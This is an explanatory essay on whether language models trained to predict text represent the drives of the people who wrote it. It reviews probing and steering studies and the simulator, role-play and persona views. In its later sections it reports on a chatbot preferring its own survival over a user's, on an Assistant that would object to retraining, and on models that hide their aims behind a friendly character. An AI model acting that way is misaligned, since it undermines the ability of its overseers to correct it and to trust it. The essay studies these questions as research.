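# Whether predicting the text of motivated people requires a language model to represent their drives

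## What it could mean for a model to represent a drive

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text. People wrote most of that text, and they write because they want, fear or need things. Researchers disagree about whether a system must represent hunger, fear or ambition internally to predict such writing well, or whether it can rely on much less, such as a very large store of facts about which words tend to follow which.

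Take a letter that breaks off in the middle of a sentence:

> Dear Anna, thank you for asking about the book. Since Tuesday I have had nothing but tea, and the woman downstairs is frying onions. I meant to tell you about chapter four, but I keep

Predicting the next word takes almost no insight. After "I keep", English grammar usually needs a verb ending in "-ing", and "thinking" is a safe guess whether or not the writer is hungry. Hunger starts to matter a few words later, because the recurring thought is probably about the onions, but a system that merely repeated the last vivid noun would make the same guess. It would be a harder test if, halfway down the page, the woman from downstairs knocked and handed over a plate of food. A good continuation would then mention food less and chapter four more. The writer never uses the word "hungry" or says that a meal changes what a person goes on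 to write about. A system that gets this right has learned something about hunger, but it is difficult to say what it has learned.

### Predicting the next word

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), over the next token given the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For the letter, a model might put a probability of 0.20 on "thinking" and 0.05 on "forgetting", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

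Training compares these probabilities with the token the writer used. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each true next token, averaged over all N tokens of the text.

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

If the true word is "thinking", the loss at that point is −ln 0.20, or about 1.6. If the model had given that word a probability of only 0.02, the loss would be about 3.9. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The formula has no term for hunger, so at this stage the model can come to keep track of hunger only if doing so makes the true next words a little more probable.

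"Next-token prediction" names a task without specifying how a system does it. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the point in its title. Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that a look-up table, which lists an output for each input, could in principle produce the same outputs as any finite system that forms internal stand-ins for things in the world.

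Developers call a model that has had only this training a base model. Given the letter, it continues writing as the hungry man, just as it would continue a chess game or a tax form. The chatbots that most people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers work with dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant and adjust the parameters, through examples and rewards, until the Assistant's replies are the kind they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) distinguishes the Assistant from the model that produces its lines. A post-trained model that receives the same letter from a user will more likely reply as the Assistant, asking whether he is all right or offering to finish the letter for him.

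### Hunger, fear and ambition

A drive is a state that pushes an organism or other agent towards some end and changes as the agent meets or misses that end. Hunger is a simple example. The body runs short of nutrients, the shortage makes the animal look for food, and eating removes the shortage. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) lists blood glucose regulation as an example of homeostasis, in which negative feedback keeps an internal state within a narrow range.

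Fear is different because it responds to a threat and fades when the threat has gone. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, describe it as a set of changes in which attention narrows towards the danger, decisions speed up and the body gets ready to act. On their account, these changes are part of the fear itself and last long enough to influence behaviour for a while before fading. Ambition changes more slowly than either. It can guide a career, and no single success reliably ends it.

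Andreas distinguishes desires from beliefs statistically. A belief is a part of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, while a desire is independent of those observations and carries a lot of information about what the agent does. Ambition fits this definition of a desire fairly well. Fear fits it badly, because it is caused by observations such as seeing a bear. Hunger falls in between, because it depends on missed meals but also on bodily states that can't be observed from outside. A system might therefore track one of these drives competently and another hardly at all.

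### Four senses of "representing a drive"

In the weakest sense, a model represents a drive if it has the concept of that drive, such as an internal representation of what hunger is, regardless of who is hungry. This representation would become active for a famine report, a restaurant review and a nature film about wolves. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They remark that models trained on human text presumably also learn concepts such as hunger and fatigue, but they did not test this.

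A model could have a good concept of hunger and still fail to infer from three days of tea that the man writing to Anna is hungry. To connect the concept to him, it needs an attributed drive, a representation that this particular writer or character is hungry now. One of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests illustrates the difference between activating a concept and attributing it to someone. A user writes that he feels great after taking 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. While the model is still processing his message, a pattern of internal activity associated with the concept "terrified" is stronger than in a version where the dose is safe. The user expresses no terror, and Sofroniew and colleagues take the activity to reflect an assessment of the situation, so it would be a mistake to read it as "this man is terrified".

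Ambition gives a clearer example of attribution. Marks and colleagues print a short story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior post. She doesn't know that he has been after the same post for months, and he protects his own chances by giving her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues hold that writing this completion requires modelling what David wants. That may be true, but rivals who betray one another are a stock plot, and a bare label on David reading "wants the job" would be enough to finish the story.

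A functional model of a drive is internal machinery in which the attributed drive rises, falls and alters predicted choices much as the real drive would. In a functional model of the letter-writer's hunger, the attributed hunger grows over the days when he has only tea and drops when he eats the plate of onions. In the meantime, it affects other predictions, such as how long he sticks with chapter four or whether he overcomes his pride and asks Anna for money. A system that has only labeled him as hungry will keep producing sentences about food after he has eaten, because nothing connects the label to the meal.

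Even then, the system itself would not be hungry, just as a flight simulator can model an emptying fuel tank without having one. An own drive, the strongest of the four, regulates the system's own conduct across situations, whichever character it is writing. If a model had one, it would affect how the model continued a tax form or a piece of computer code as well as the letter. Yetman uses an old philosophical distinction between states that are supposed to fit the world and states that the world is supposed to be made to fit. An attributed drive is of the first kind, so it is wrong if the writer is not actually hungry. An own drive is closer to the second kind, where the way to resolve a mismatch is to change the world.

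Goldenberg and Gross set a standard near this end of the range. A functional model of fear only has to predict that a frightened person's attention narrows, but they ask whether a language model's own processing undergoes a sustained reorganisation. They conclude that Claude's does not, and that Anthropic found a system that has learned to represent emotional concepts. They base their argument on how such networks are built and on what Anthropic measured, and they report no new experiment.

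Not every creature progresses through the four senses in order. A newborn baby, for example, has its own drive to eat but no concept of hunger.

### The writer and the starving man

So far the letter's author has been a hungry man, but a well-fed novelist could write the same words for a starving character. Two people's drives would then bear on the next sentence, because the character wants the onions and the novelist wants the scene to work, and perhaps wants to finish the chapter. A real letter can wander off into train times and the price of stamps, while a novelist has probably put the woman downstairs in the story for a reason. Marks and colleagues account for this when they say that completing the story about Linda and David takes a model of the story's implied author as well as of the two characters.

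The letter could also come from a swindler who has eaten well and is playing a hungry character because he expects Anna to send a cheque.

A language model adds one more layer to the same separation, because the words it produces belong to a character, such as the letter-writer or the Assistant. When the Assistant writes "I'm worried about this", the sentence is good evidence of how the model portrays the Assistant. We need a different kind of evidence to tell whether anything in the model corresponds to worry, and in which of the four senses.

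### What counts as evidence

Good continuations alone cannot show whether a model represents a drive. In an example from Yetman, Maha is driving home from work when her partner rings and asks her to collect the children from school, which she has never driven to from there. She arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, tried every street in turn, or taken every right turn out of habit in a town where that happens to work. The outcome is the same in each case. Similarly, a model might write a plausible letter whether or not it represents the writer's drive.

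Researchers therefore examine the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces for each token. They often do this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) defines a probe as a function from an internal activation to a set of probabilities over labels, which here could be "hungry" and "fed". A researcher trains the probe on letters where the answer is known and then tests it on new ones. The probe has to be small, because a powerful one could compute the label from other information in the activations, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

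A probe can perform well without detecting what it was trained to detect. Yetman reports that Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activations. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, for some probes to below chance. They had apparently learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the training examples. A probe trained to detect hunger could similarly be detecting words about food.

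A well-chosen control can help show whether a model represents a state or only the subject matter that usually goes with it. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that marks pain in the internal activity of 25 models, then tested it on sentences that describe an injury but state that the person feels nothing. On a standardised scale, sentences about pain scored about +0.7 to +0.9, and those about painless injuries scored between −0.4 and +0.3. The painless injuries still scored above all the other controls, so the direction also responded slightly to injury itself. For hunger, the matching control would be a detailed description of a banquet by someone too full to eat any more.

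*Amnesic Probing* (2020) points out a deeper problem with probes, which is that a model may never use the information a probe can extract from it. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the model's internal activity and see whether the output changes. The researcher can remove the information, or steer the model by adding or removing a direction in its activity while it generates text.

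Andreas describes an early experiment that found a representation of sentiment in a language model and tested whether changing it affected what the model wrote. Radford and colleagues trained a small model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the model predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. When the researchers fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote glowing or hostile reviews, respectively.

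How an intervention changes the text matters as much as whether it changes it. If increasing activity along a supposed hunger direction only makes the word "soup" appear more often in the letter, the researcher has probably found the concept of hunger. The case for a functional model is much better if the writer starts settling for stale bread and loses interest in chapter four, and if activity along that direction falls without further intervention once the food arrives. However, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews earlier findings that interventions can leave some of the target information behind or work by damaging neighbouring properties. And when an intervention changes nothing, the model may have had another way to produce the same words.

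Harding also requires that the internal state could, in principle, be wrong. Yetman drops this requirement, arguing that a map with only the motorways right will serve a driver who never leaves them. The requirement seems worth keeping as a test for attributed drives. If a model has wrongly represented the swindler as hungry, its predictions should fail at a predictable point, around when the cheque arrives and he doesn't buy food.

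Asking the model is a poor substitute for any of this. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes models with a pain state that a probe could read and that changed their behaviour. The models could learn to name the state without error, but when questioned in the study, they reported it no more often than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

### Four views

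Andreas holds that models, in predicting the next word, sometimes infer a partial picture of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. Marks and colleagues attribute the drives to characters and describe the model as something like an author or actor with a vast repertoire of them. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, treats the model as a predictor that need not resemble the people it predicts, just as an actress can play someone's mistakes without being prone to them herself. The last view starts from the body, and *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a version of it, arguing that people's sensations of the inside of their own bodies are hard to acquire through language alone.

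## The view that prediction builds models of the people who write

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, makes the most direct argument that predicting text leads a model to represent the people who wrote it. He divides the argument into two claims. The first, C1, is that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's writer and of other people the text mentions. The second, C2, is that these representations cause what the model writes next, much as a person's state of mind causes what they say. For the man writing to Anna, C1 means that a model can attribute hunger to him, and C2 means that this attribution affects the rest of his letter. Neither claim implies that the model itself wants anything in the way a person does. Andreas compares the way a model has goals to the way robot-planning software has them.

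Andreas illustrates the idea with a short story completed by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Lou leaves a lunchbox in the freezer at work, and Syd, who forgot to pack lunch, eats what is in it. The story ends with Syd refilling the box from the vending machine so that Lou won't notice. Whatever produced that ending at least kept track of what Syd was trying to do and what Lou would otherwise find out. But GPT-3 also wrote a passage in which the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then remembers her mother always making it for her. Andreas attributes such errors to a failure to model a writer with coherent beliefs and goals.

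### From a desire to a sentence

Andreas takes his picture of a writer from the belief-desire-intention model, which he traces to the philosopher Michael Bratman. A belief is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. A desire is a ranking or weighting of possible futures, and an intention is what the agent decides to do in view of both. Andreas turns this into an account of how text comes about, with a random draw at each step:

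1. (B, D) ~ p_agent. Draw a person with beliefs B and desires D from the population.
2. I ~ p_intention( · | B, D). Given those beliefs and desires, draw something the person means to communicate.
3. U ~ p_utterance( · | I). Given that intention, draw the words.

In the letter, the writer believes that Anna is kind and wants to eat. He therefore intends to let her know how things stand without begging, and the words he chooses are about tea and onions. A language model in training sees only the words. Their overall distribution adds up every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that could have led to them:

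p(U) = Σ p(U | I) p(I | B, D) p(B, D)

Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of p(U), the distribution of utterances. A network need not infer a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions to approximate this distribution, but he argues that it will often predict better if it does. He imagines a model that has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then picks "sentient" as the next word. Few people have ever defended this claim, so the model can't rely on having seen the rest of the sentence. To continue plausibly, it needs some idea of what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would believe.

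A neural network has no parts labelled as beliefs or desires, so Andreas uses the statistical distinction introduced earlier, in which a desire carries information about an agent's actions but not about its past observations. Suppose two lodgers smell the same frying onions. One goes downstairs to ask for a plate, and the other shuts the window. Their observations can't explain the difference, so whatever in each lodger's state does explain it is a desire.

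### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. Its articles consist of simple propositions such as "cats are mammals", and three kinds of author write them in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each author writes an article by drawing at random from his beliefs. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of length ten and trained a small language model on them without labeling the articles by author.

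Training rewards such a model for inferring who is writing, because this improves its predictions. Suppose that the A and B lists are equally long and have no propositions in common. A model that ignores authorship always gives a 1/2 chance that the next proposition comes from the A list. A model that takes authorship into account can rule out a B-type author after one A proposition. An A-type author is then twice as likely as an O-type, and the chance that the next proposition comes from the A list rises to 5/6. After five A propositions in a row, it is 65/66. On average, the part of the training loss that comes from predicting the right list falls from 0.69 to 0.45 after one A proposition and to about 0.08 after five.

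The trained model seems to have done this. When Andreas sampled new articles from it, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type, and the other 36% only with an O-type. A linear probe on the model's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy in articles it had not seen. If the lists are as assumed above and each token is a whole proposition, no method could do better, because an O-type author sometimes draws five propositions in a row from the same list, and this alone would mislead even a perfect reasoner about 2% of the time.

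Those results support C1 in this small world. To test C2, Andreas set the model's starting state to the average of its states on A-type articles. The model then produced A-type propositions 89% of the time and O-type output otherwise.

The encyclopedia also helps answer a common objection, that language models contradict themselves too often to be modelling anyone. The model contradicts itself from one article to the next because the encyclopedia's writers disagree, but each article can still be consistent. Andreas thinks the internet is also incoherent as a whole, though most individual documents are coherent.

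But this encyclopedia's authors have only beliefs, not goals. An author's type never changes during an article, so a model can label the author after a few propositions and keep that label. A comparable test for hunger would need authors who keep returning to food until they mention a meal, then write about other things for a while.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give a more general mathematical argument. They assume that hidden concepts c generate both the text so far, x, and the next token, and that training has brought the model's predictions to the true probabilities. Under several further conditions, they prove that the model's internal representation of the text is approximately

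f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)] + b

The bracket lists the log probability of every possible combination of concepts, given the text. A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector, so the representation is close to a linear function of those log probabilities, which would explain why simple probes work as well as they do. The entries of A depend on how much different next tokens shift the probability of each combination, so a combination whose probability doesn't shift gets no weight. The approximation also requires the text and its next token together to nearly determine the concepts. Liu and colleagues mention a speaker's intent as something that may not show in the words, so their theorem is weakest for desires that people keep to themselves. Their experiments on real models did not test desires.

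### Star ratings and Professor Smith

Andreas also reviews evidence from models of real text, including the sentiment neuron, the unit in a model of Amazon reviews that could tell favourable reviews from hostile ones. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) measured the unit's accuracy on IMDB film reviews, although the model had trained only on product reviews. The single unit scored 92.30%, and a classifier using all 4,096 units scored 92.88%. Nearly all the model's information about sentiment was therefore in one unit, which the model learned by predicting text, without star ratings.

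Andreas takes the unit to represent the reviewer's communicative intention to express a good or bad opinion, but it is a poor substitute for a desire. People criticize a kettle because it leaked, so their opinion depends heavily on what they have observed, which makes it more like a belief by Andreas's own definition. Radford and colleagues also describe the unit as tracking local sentiment, which rises and falls within a review, whereas a customer's desire for a refund would persist from one sentence to the next. Even when they fixed the unit at its negative setting, one of the generated reviews began "Great little item" before it got to the complaint.

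Only one of Andreas's case studies is about desires, and it uses only prompts. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The models tested often repeated the misconceptions, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers then gave GPT-3 different prompts before the questions. A "helpful" prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who deliberates carefully and wants to tell the truth, while a "harmful" prompt contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Neither prompt included answers to the test questions.

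According to Andreas, about 38% of answers were truthful with the default prompt, 58% with the Professor Smith prompt, and less than 20% with the harmful prompt. He takes this as evidence that the model can represent an author's wish to inform and write accordingly.

The original results support that reading less well. Lin and colleagues report that the default prompt produced 20.4% truthful answers and the helpful one 58.1%. The difference is about 38 points, so Andreas may have mistaken the size of the gain for the starting value. The larger gain does little to help his case, because the benchmark counts "No comment" as a truthful answer. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, and three other prompts did slightly better, at 23.3% to 24.0%. The share that were informative, whether true or not, fell from 97.6% to 63.3%. Most of the gain in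 truthfulness therefore came from uninformative answers, which fit a speaker who wants to avoid mistakes better than a professor who wants to inform people.

The prompt also stated the professor's desire outright, so the model did not have to infer it. Nobody looked inside GPT-3 for a representation of the desire, and the result could have come from a simple association between scholarly introductions and cautious answers.

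Andreas has better evidence for beliefs. In 2021 he, Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye trained linear probes on models reading text adventures and simple laboratory protocols, and recovered facts about the objects in them with up to 97% accuracy. When they edited a model's representation of a beaker to make it empty, the model never then gave an instruction to pour it out. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model keeps track of what a character in a story believes. The model gives each character, object and state an internal tag, and uses these tags to look up the answer when asked about a character's belief. If the text says one character can see another, the model creates a further tag and uses it to update the observer's beliefs.

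Researchers have no comparably detailed account for desires. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether "belief" or "desire" usefully describes a model's behaviour, and their positive finding is that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) found only a few attempts to learn desires from data, even among engineers who use machine learning to build belief-desire-intention agents.

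This gap is compatible with Andreas's claims, since he says the experiments reveal only "narrow slices" of mental states that are useful for particular tasks. He also says that inferring a writer's goals could go wrong because the model has to discover hidden variables without labels, and decades of work on learning grammar this way show that such systems often settle on the wrong ones. He suggests that even a small number of documents annotated with their writers' beliefs and goals might help. He sets emotion aside as a complication, and the research on emotion vectors came later.

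### Looking for goals and wishes inside models

Since then, several researchers have looked for goals in models' internal activity. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model lists of small jobs, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and asked it to write code for each in turn. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones) whose outputs reveal the next job. Three tokens before the code for a job began, the researchers could turn these outputs into a correct plain-English description of the job over 90% of the time. When they transplanted the same signal into a program in another language, the model did the job there about 87% of the time, in that language's syntax.

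The signal is therefore a fairly abstract representation of what the model is about to do, and it affects what the model does. But the goal is a task set by the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer any writer's wishes. The same limit applies to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), in which a probe decoded the next move of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in a navigation task with 66% accuracy. The best probe's accuracy for the next five moves together was only 7%, though this is still far above chance.

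Sen Sharma and colleagues also investigated how a model sticks to a goal, and their answer could matter for the hungry letter-writer. The networks in the encyclopedia and review experiments pass a running summary from each token to the next. Most current language models are transformers, which can carry a summary forward like this for only a limited number of tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that their model repeatedly compares the task list with the code written so far to identify what remains to be done. When they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from the task list, the model switched to the substituted job about 94% of the time. Changing the heads' record of progress moved the model to the predicted job about 57% of the time, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads.

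A model might handle the letter similarly, by recomputing the man's hunger at each word from the days of tea and, later, the plate of food. Comparing a need with what has already been done to meet it is a large part of what a functional model of hunger would have to do. But the task list states the goal, while the reader of the letter has to infer it. When a prompt only implied a rule through examples, descriptions of the rule obtained from the same heads were right 36% of the time on average.

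Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, comes closest to testing C1 for a desire. In each message in the experiment, the sender presents something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. One sender says he is proud of it and doesn't usually share his work, while another asks for blunt comments on its flaws. Both messages end in the same words. Kwon trained a linear probe on the model's state after that ending and tested it on phrasings it had not seen. The probe identified the sender's wish with 99% accuracy in the base versions of two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that only counted words was right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Training on prediction alone was evidently enough for both models to pick up the difference.

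In a harder version, the sender never mentions what he wants. If the birdhouse is a birthday present for his mother, he presumably hopes for appreciation, but if it is going into his portfolio, he probably wants scrutiny. Probes identified the implied wish with 87% to 95% accuracy across six post-trained models. The word-counting classifier reached 65% this time, so the wording partly revealed the wish. Kwon also tested whether the probes were just detecting warmth by training them only on warm messages. They could still identify the wish in neutral messages, but their accuracy fell to between 63% and 83%.

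The support for C2 is less consistent. Without steering, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-3B withheld unwanted feedback from only 65% of senders who wanted recognition. Steering along a direction closely related to the wish raised this to 98%, and in Llama-3.1-8B from 57% to 85%. Three of the six models already respected the wish most of the time, which left little for steering to improve. In the Qwen models where steering worked, it also removed most of the criticism that other senders had explicitly asked for. Kwon then compared senders who want someone to listen to a problem with senders who want a solution. The probes still distinguished the two with 71% to 86% accuracy, but steering along random directions changed the replies about as much as steering along the learned one.

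Kwon's work supports C1 for desires more strongly than anything in Andreas's paper, because the models had to infer the wish and the probes found it in base models. But it is one independent researcher's study of synthetic messages, and the wish concerns the reply the sender hopes to get, which people have good reason to make plain. The steering tests measured how an Assistant answers the sender. The experiment did not test whether a represented wish shapes what the sender writes next, which C2 also implies. Nothing in the messages satisfies the wish, so a fixed label such as "wants praise" would be enough to explain the results.

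Desires for food have been harder to find. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) used dialogues in which two people negotiate over food, water and firewood. They took a model's internal activity while it read a dialogue, fed it into a second copy of the same model and asked the copy how much each negotiator wanted each item. With activity from the first few layers, the copy was right between 33% and 41% of the time. With activity from layer 24, this dropped to between 2% and 13%, although the copy may have been unable to use activity from so late in the network. The copy did worse on the negotiators' intentions, which it identified correctly no more than about 21% of the time. The method did much better on a set of persuasion dialogues, where it recovered the persuader's desire from one model's early layers about 95% of the time. This may be because a persuader's aim is easier to guess from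 his role, while a negotiator has reason to hide what he needs most.

Li and colleagues also give an example in which a model correctly answers that a user wants firewood, but offers him water when simply told to negotiate.

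## The view that the model plays characters who have the drives

In the negotiation dialogues, the wish for firewood belonged to one of the negotiators, not to the model. Several writers apply this distinction to language models in general. They describe a model as running or playing many characters, and they attribute the drives to the characters. They disagree about whether the model might also have aims of its own.

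### Laws and the creatures that obey them

The idea owes most to janus, a pseudonymous writer who spent long hours generating text with GPT-3 and argued in 2022 that it fitted none of the usual categories of AI. An agent pursues a goal, but GPT-3 would write a character with one goal and then, given a different opening, one with the opposite goal. An oracle tries to give true answers, but GPT-3 gave false ones when the text suggested that the speaker would get things wrong. Janus proposed calling such a model a "simulator" and the people and things in its text "simulacra".

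In janus's view, a trained model is like the laws of physics. Those laws govern how a hungry wolf moves, how a deer runs and how snow falls, but they aren't hungry themselves and they apply equally to the wolf and the deer. The model is similarly a rule that gives probabilities for the next token based on the text so far. Repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities and adding it to the text makes a situation unfold. The man writing to Anna is part of one such situation, and on this view his hunger belongs to him, as the wolf's does to the wolf, and not to the model.

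A model trained only to predict can therefore simulate characters who pursue any goal, with any level of skill up to its own. One of janus's examples is the ambitious villain whose pride brings him down. Because this plot is familiar, a good predictor will write his schemes competently for several chapters and then write his downfall, which a system that shared his ambition would have no reason to do.

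According to janus, training a base model does not encourage even the modest aim of predicting well. A model with that aim would have reason to steer towards easy text and to avoid being switched off, and training encourages neither. The next token in training always comes from the document, whatever the model predicted, so the model's output never has consequences that training could reward. This argument is only about what training encourages, so it doesn't rule out a network acquiring an aim by accident. It also stops applying once post-training starts to reward text that the model wrote itself.

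*Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* identifies a possible gap in this view, even before post-training. Suppose a model finds a good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. If the next model also has the internal computation that produced the explanation, that computation now predicts human writing better, so training strengthens it. Over several rounds, training could favour computations that shift human writing towards what they predict. This is a thought experiment about selection, though, and it doesn't require anything in the model to plan or to be satisfied when the explanation spreads.

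The comparison with physics works less well for hunger. Physics needs no law about hunger because the wolf's empty stomach is part of the situation that the laws act on. The letter to Anna contains only words about tea and onions, so if the writer's hunger is to grow by Thursday and shrink when the plate arrives, the model has to supply whatever the words leave out. Here janus agrees that a few pages of text omit most of the situation, and that a simulator has to fill in details as it goes. Unlike the laws of physics, a rule for continuing people's letters therefore probably needs some psychology built into it.

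### A character who stays undecided

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, borrow from janus and describe the idea as acting. In their example, developers turn a base model into a chatbot by placing a short script, hidden from the user, before the conversation. The script describes a helpful AI and includes some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is what such a character would say, so the model plays that part. The conversation then adds to the script and can override it. For example, a user can steer the model into the part of a rejected lover, because love triangles are common in the stories it trained on.

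Shanahan and colleagues think that a language model is less like an actor who has studied one scripted character than like an improviser who keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the scene goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks with it, but a chatbot need not have picked anything to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object, then has the chatbot generate that reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers, which shouldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues add that a chatbot could easily settle on an object by writing it down in notes hidden from the player.

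They call this range of open possibilities a superposition, by which they mean a probability distribution over characters. One way to write it is

p(next token | text) = Σ p(character | text) × p(next token | character, text)

Suppose the letter so far makes it 90% likely that the writer is a hungry man and 10% likely that he is a swindler. The next line asks Anna to send a cheque rather than food. If 10% of hungry men and 50% of swindlers would write that, the probability of a swindler rises to 36%. The prediction for the next sentence then has to be a mixture of what the two would write.

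This makes it harder to interpret a probe for hunger. A middling score might equally mean that the model represents a slightly hungry man, or that it represents both a starving man and a well-fed man pretending to starve, with neither ruled out.

Shanahan and colleagues expressly take no position on whether the model represents its characters internally. They want a vocabulary that describes behaviour without treating a chatbot as a person, and by their definition a look-up table with the right entries would count as role-playing. Their account therefore attributes hunger to the character, but leaves open whether anything inside the model keeps track of it.

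Regenerating a chatbot's reply many times is a useful test of its behaviour. The answers will vary widely if the chatbot is making something up, but will stay roughly the same if it has absorbed a false belief from its training text. A researcher could stop the letter on Friday and generate fifty continuations. If the man accepted stale bread in nearly all of them, the text would have largely settled for the model that he was hungry, though the test would not show how.

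Of all the drives, Shanahan and colleagues discuss self-preservation at the most length. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that, if it had to choose between his survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". They attribute this to the training text, in which nearly everyone who says "I" has a body that can die. A person who wants to survive wants a particular body to stay alive, but it is unclear what a chatbot playing such a character would try to protect. It could be the servers, the process answering all current users, the single conversation, or a saved copy that someone could restart later. The character might take itself to be any of these until something in the conversation rules that out. Hunger would be just as hard to connect to the system, because no part of the system is deprived of anything when the character misses a meal.

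Shanahan and colleagues describe the model's behavior as "role-play all the way down", with no real self behind the characters. They do not find this especially reassuring, because a chatbot that can send email or move money could do as much damage by acting out a wish to survive as by having one. They limit their argument to base models, and say that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training used in post-training, may start to break down the distinction between the model and its characters.

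### The Assistant as one more character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic apply the idea to post-trained models. In what they call the persona selection model, a language model learns by predicting text to simulate a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. They claim that post-training then picks out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

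They describe post-training as a change in probabilities. After pre-training, the model has many hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like, such as kind, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is evidence for or against these hypotheses. If developers reward a patient reply to an insulting question, hypotheses in which the Assistant is patient become more probable and the others become less so. Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further.

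The Assistant is thus a character like David, who gave Linda a lukewarm reference because he wanted the job himself. A reader can use David's ambition to predict what he will do without thinking that the model is ambitious. Marks and colleagues likewise consider it sensible to ascribe beliefs or goals to the Assistant, but risky to ascribe them to the underlying model. For instance, if the Assistant prefers not to answer harmful requests, one can predict that it will also object to retraining that would make it answer them.

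In one experiment they cite as evidence, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. It had evidently learned something about a character and used it to play the part, but speaking German is a habit, not a drive.

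Other evidence bears more directly on drives. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as if it had inherited the craving too. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that the model borrows from human characters when it plays the Assistant. This is weak evidence, because popular articles about sugar use exactly these phrases and the model could have learned them along with the facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence, because it sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and tended to reason worse when it did. Fear has similar effects on people, although a model might also produce panicky text because it is already playing badly.

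The theory also implies that if developers want an assistant without feelings, training it to deny having any could backfire. People who deny their feelings in books and letters often have them, so this training might lead the model to represent the Assistant as hiding something. The model would then be predicting the words of a character with a concealed resentment, which could affect the Assistant's other behavior.

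The theory is hard to test because its supporters can explain away many failures. Marks and colleagues compare an assistant's odd mistakes to a story character's claim that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the error or may not have known better. Similarly, if the letter-writer keeps longing for onions after he has eaten them, he might be a greedy man, or the model might be bad at writing about hunger. A supporter can choose either explanation after seeing the text. The theory becomes easier to test when its supporters predict in advance which change in a character's situation should change his behaviour.

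### Whether anything stands behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether fully understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict what the product does. One extreme view is that the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. People who hold this view often draw the model as a shoggoth (a tentacled monster from horror fiction) wearing a friendly mask. The model's aims might not resemble any human drive, and it could in principle stop playing the Assistant.

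At the other extreme, the model is a neutral engine, like a computer's operating system, and the Assistant is a person in the simulation it runs. When the Assistant pursues a goal, the engine has no preference about the outcome. Post-training may have changed the simulation, or added something simple such as a filter for sexual content, but it has not created a second agent.
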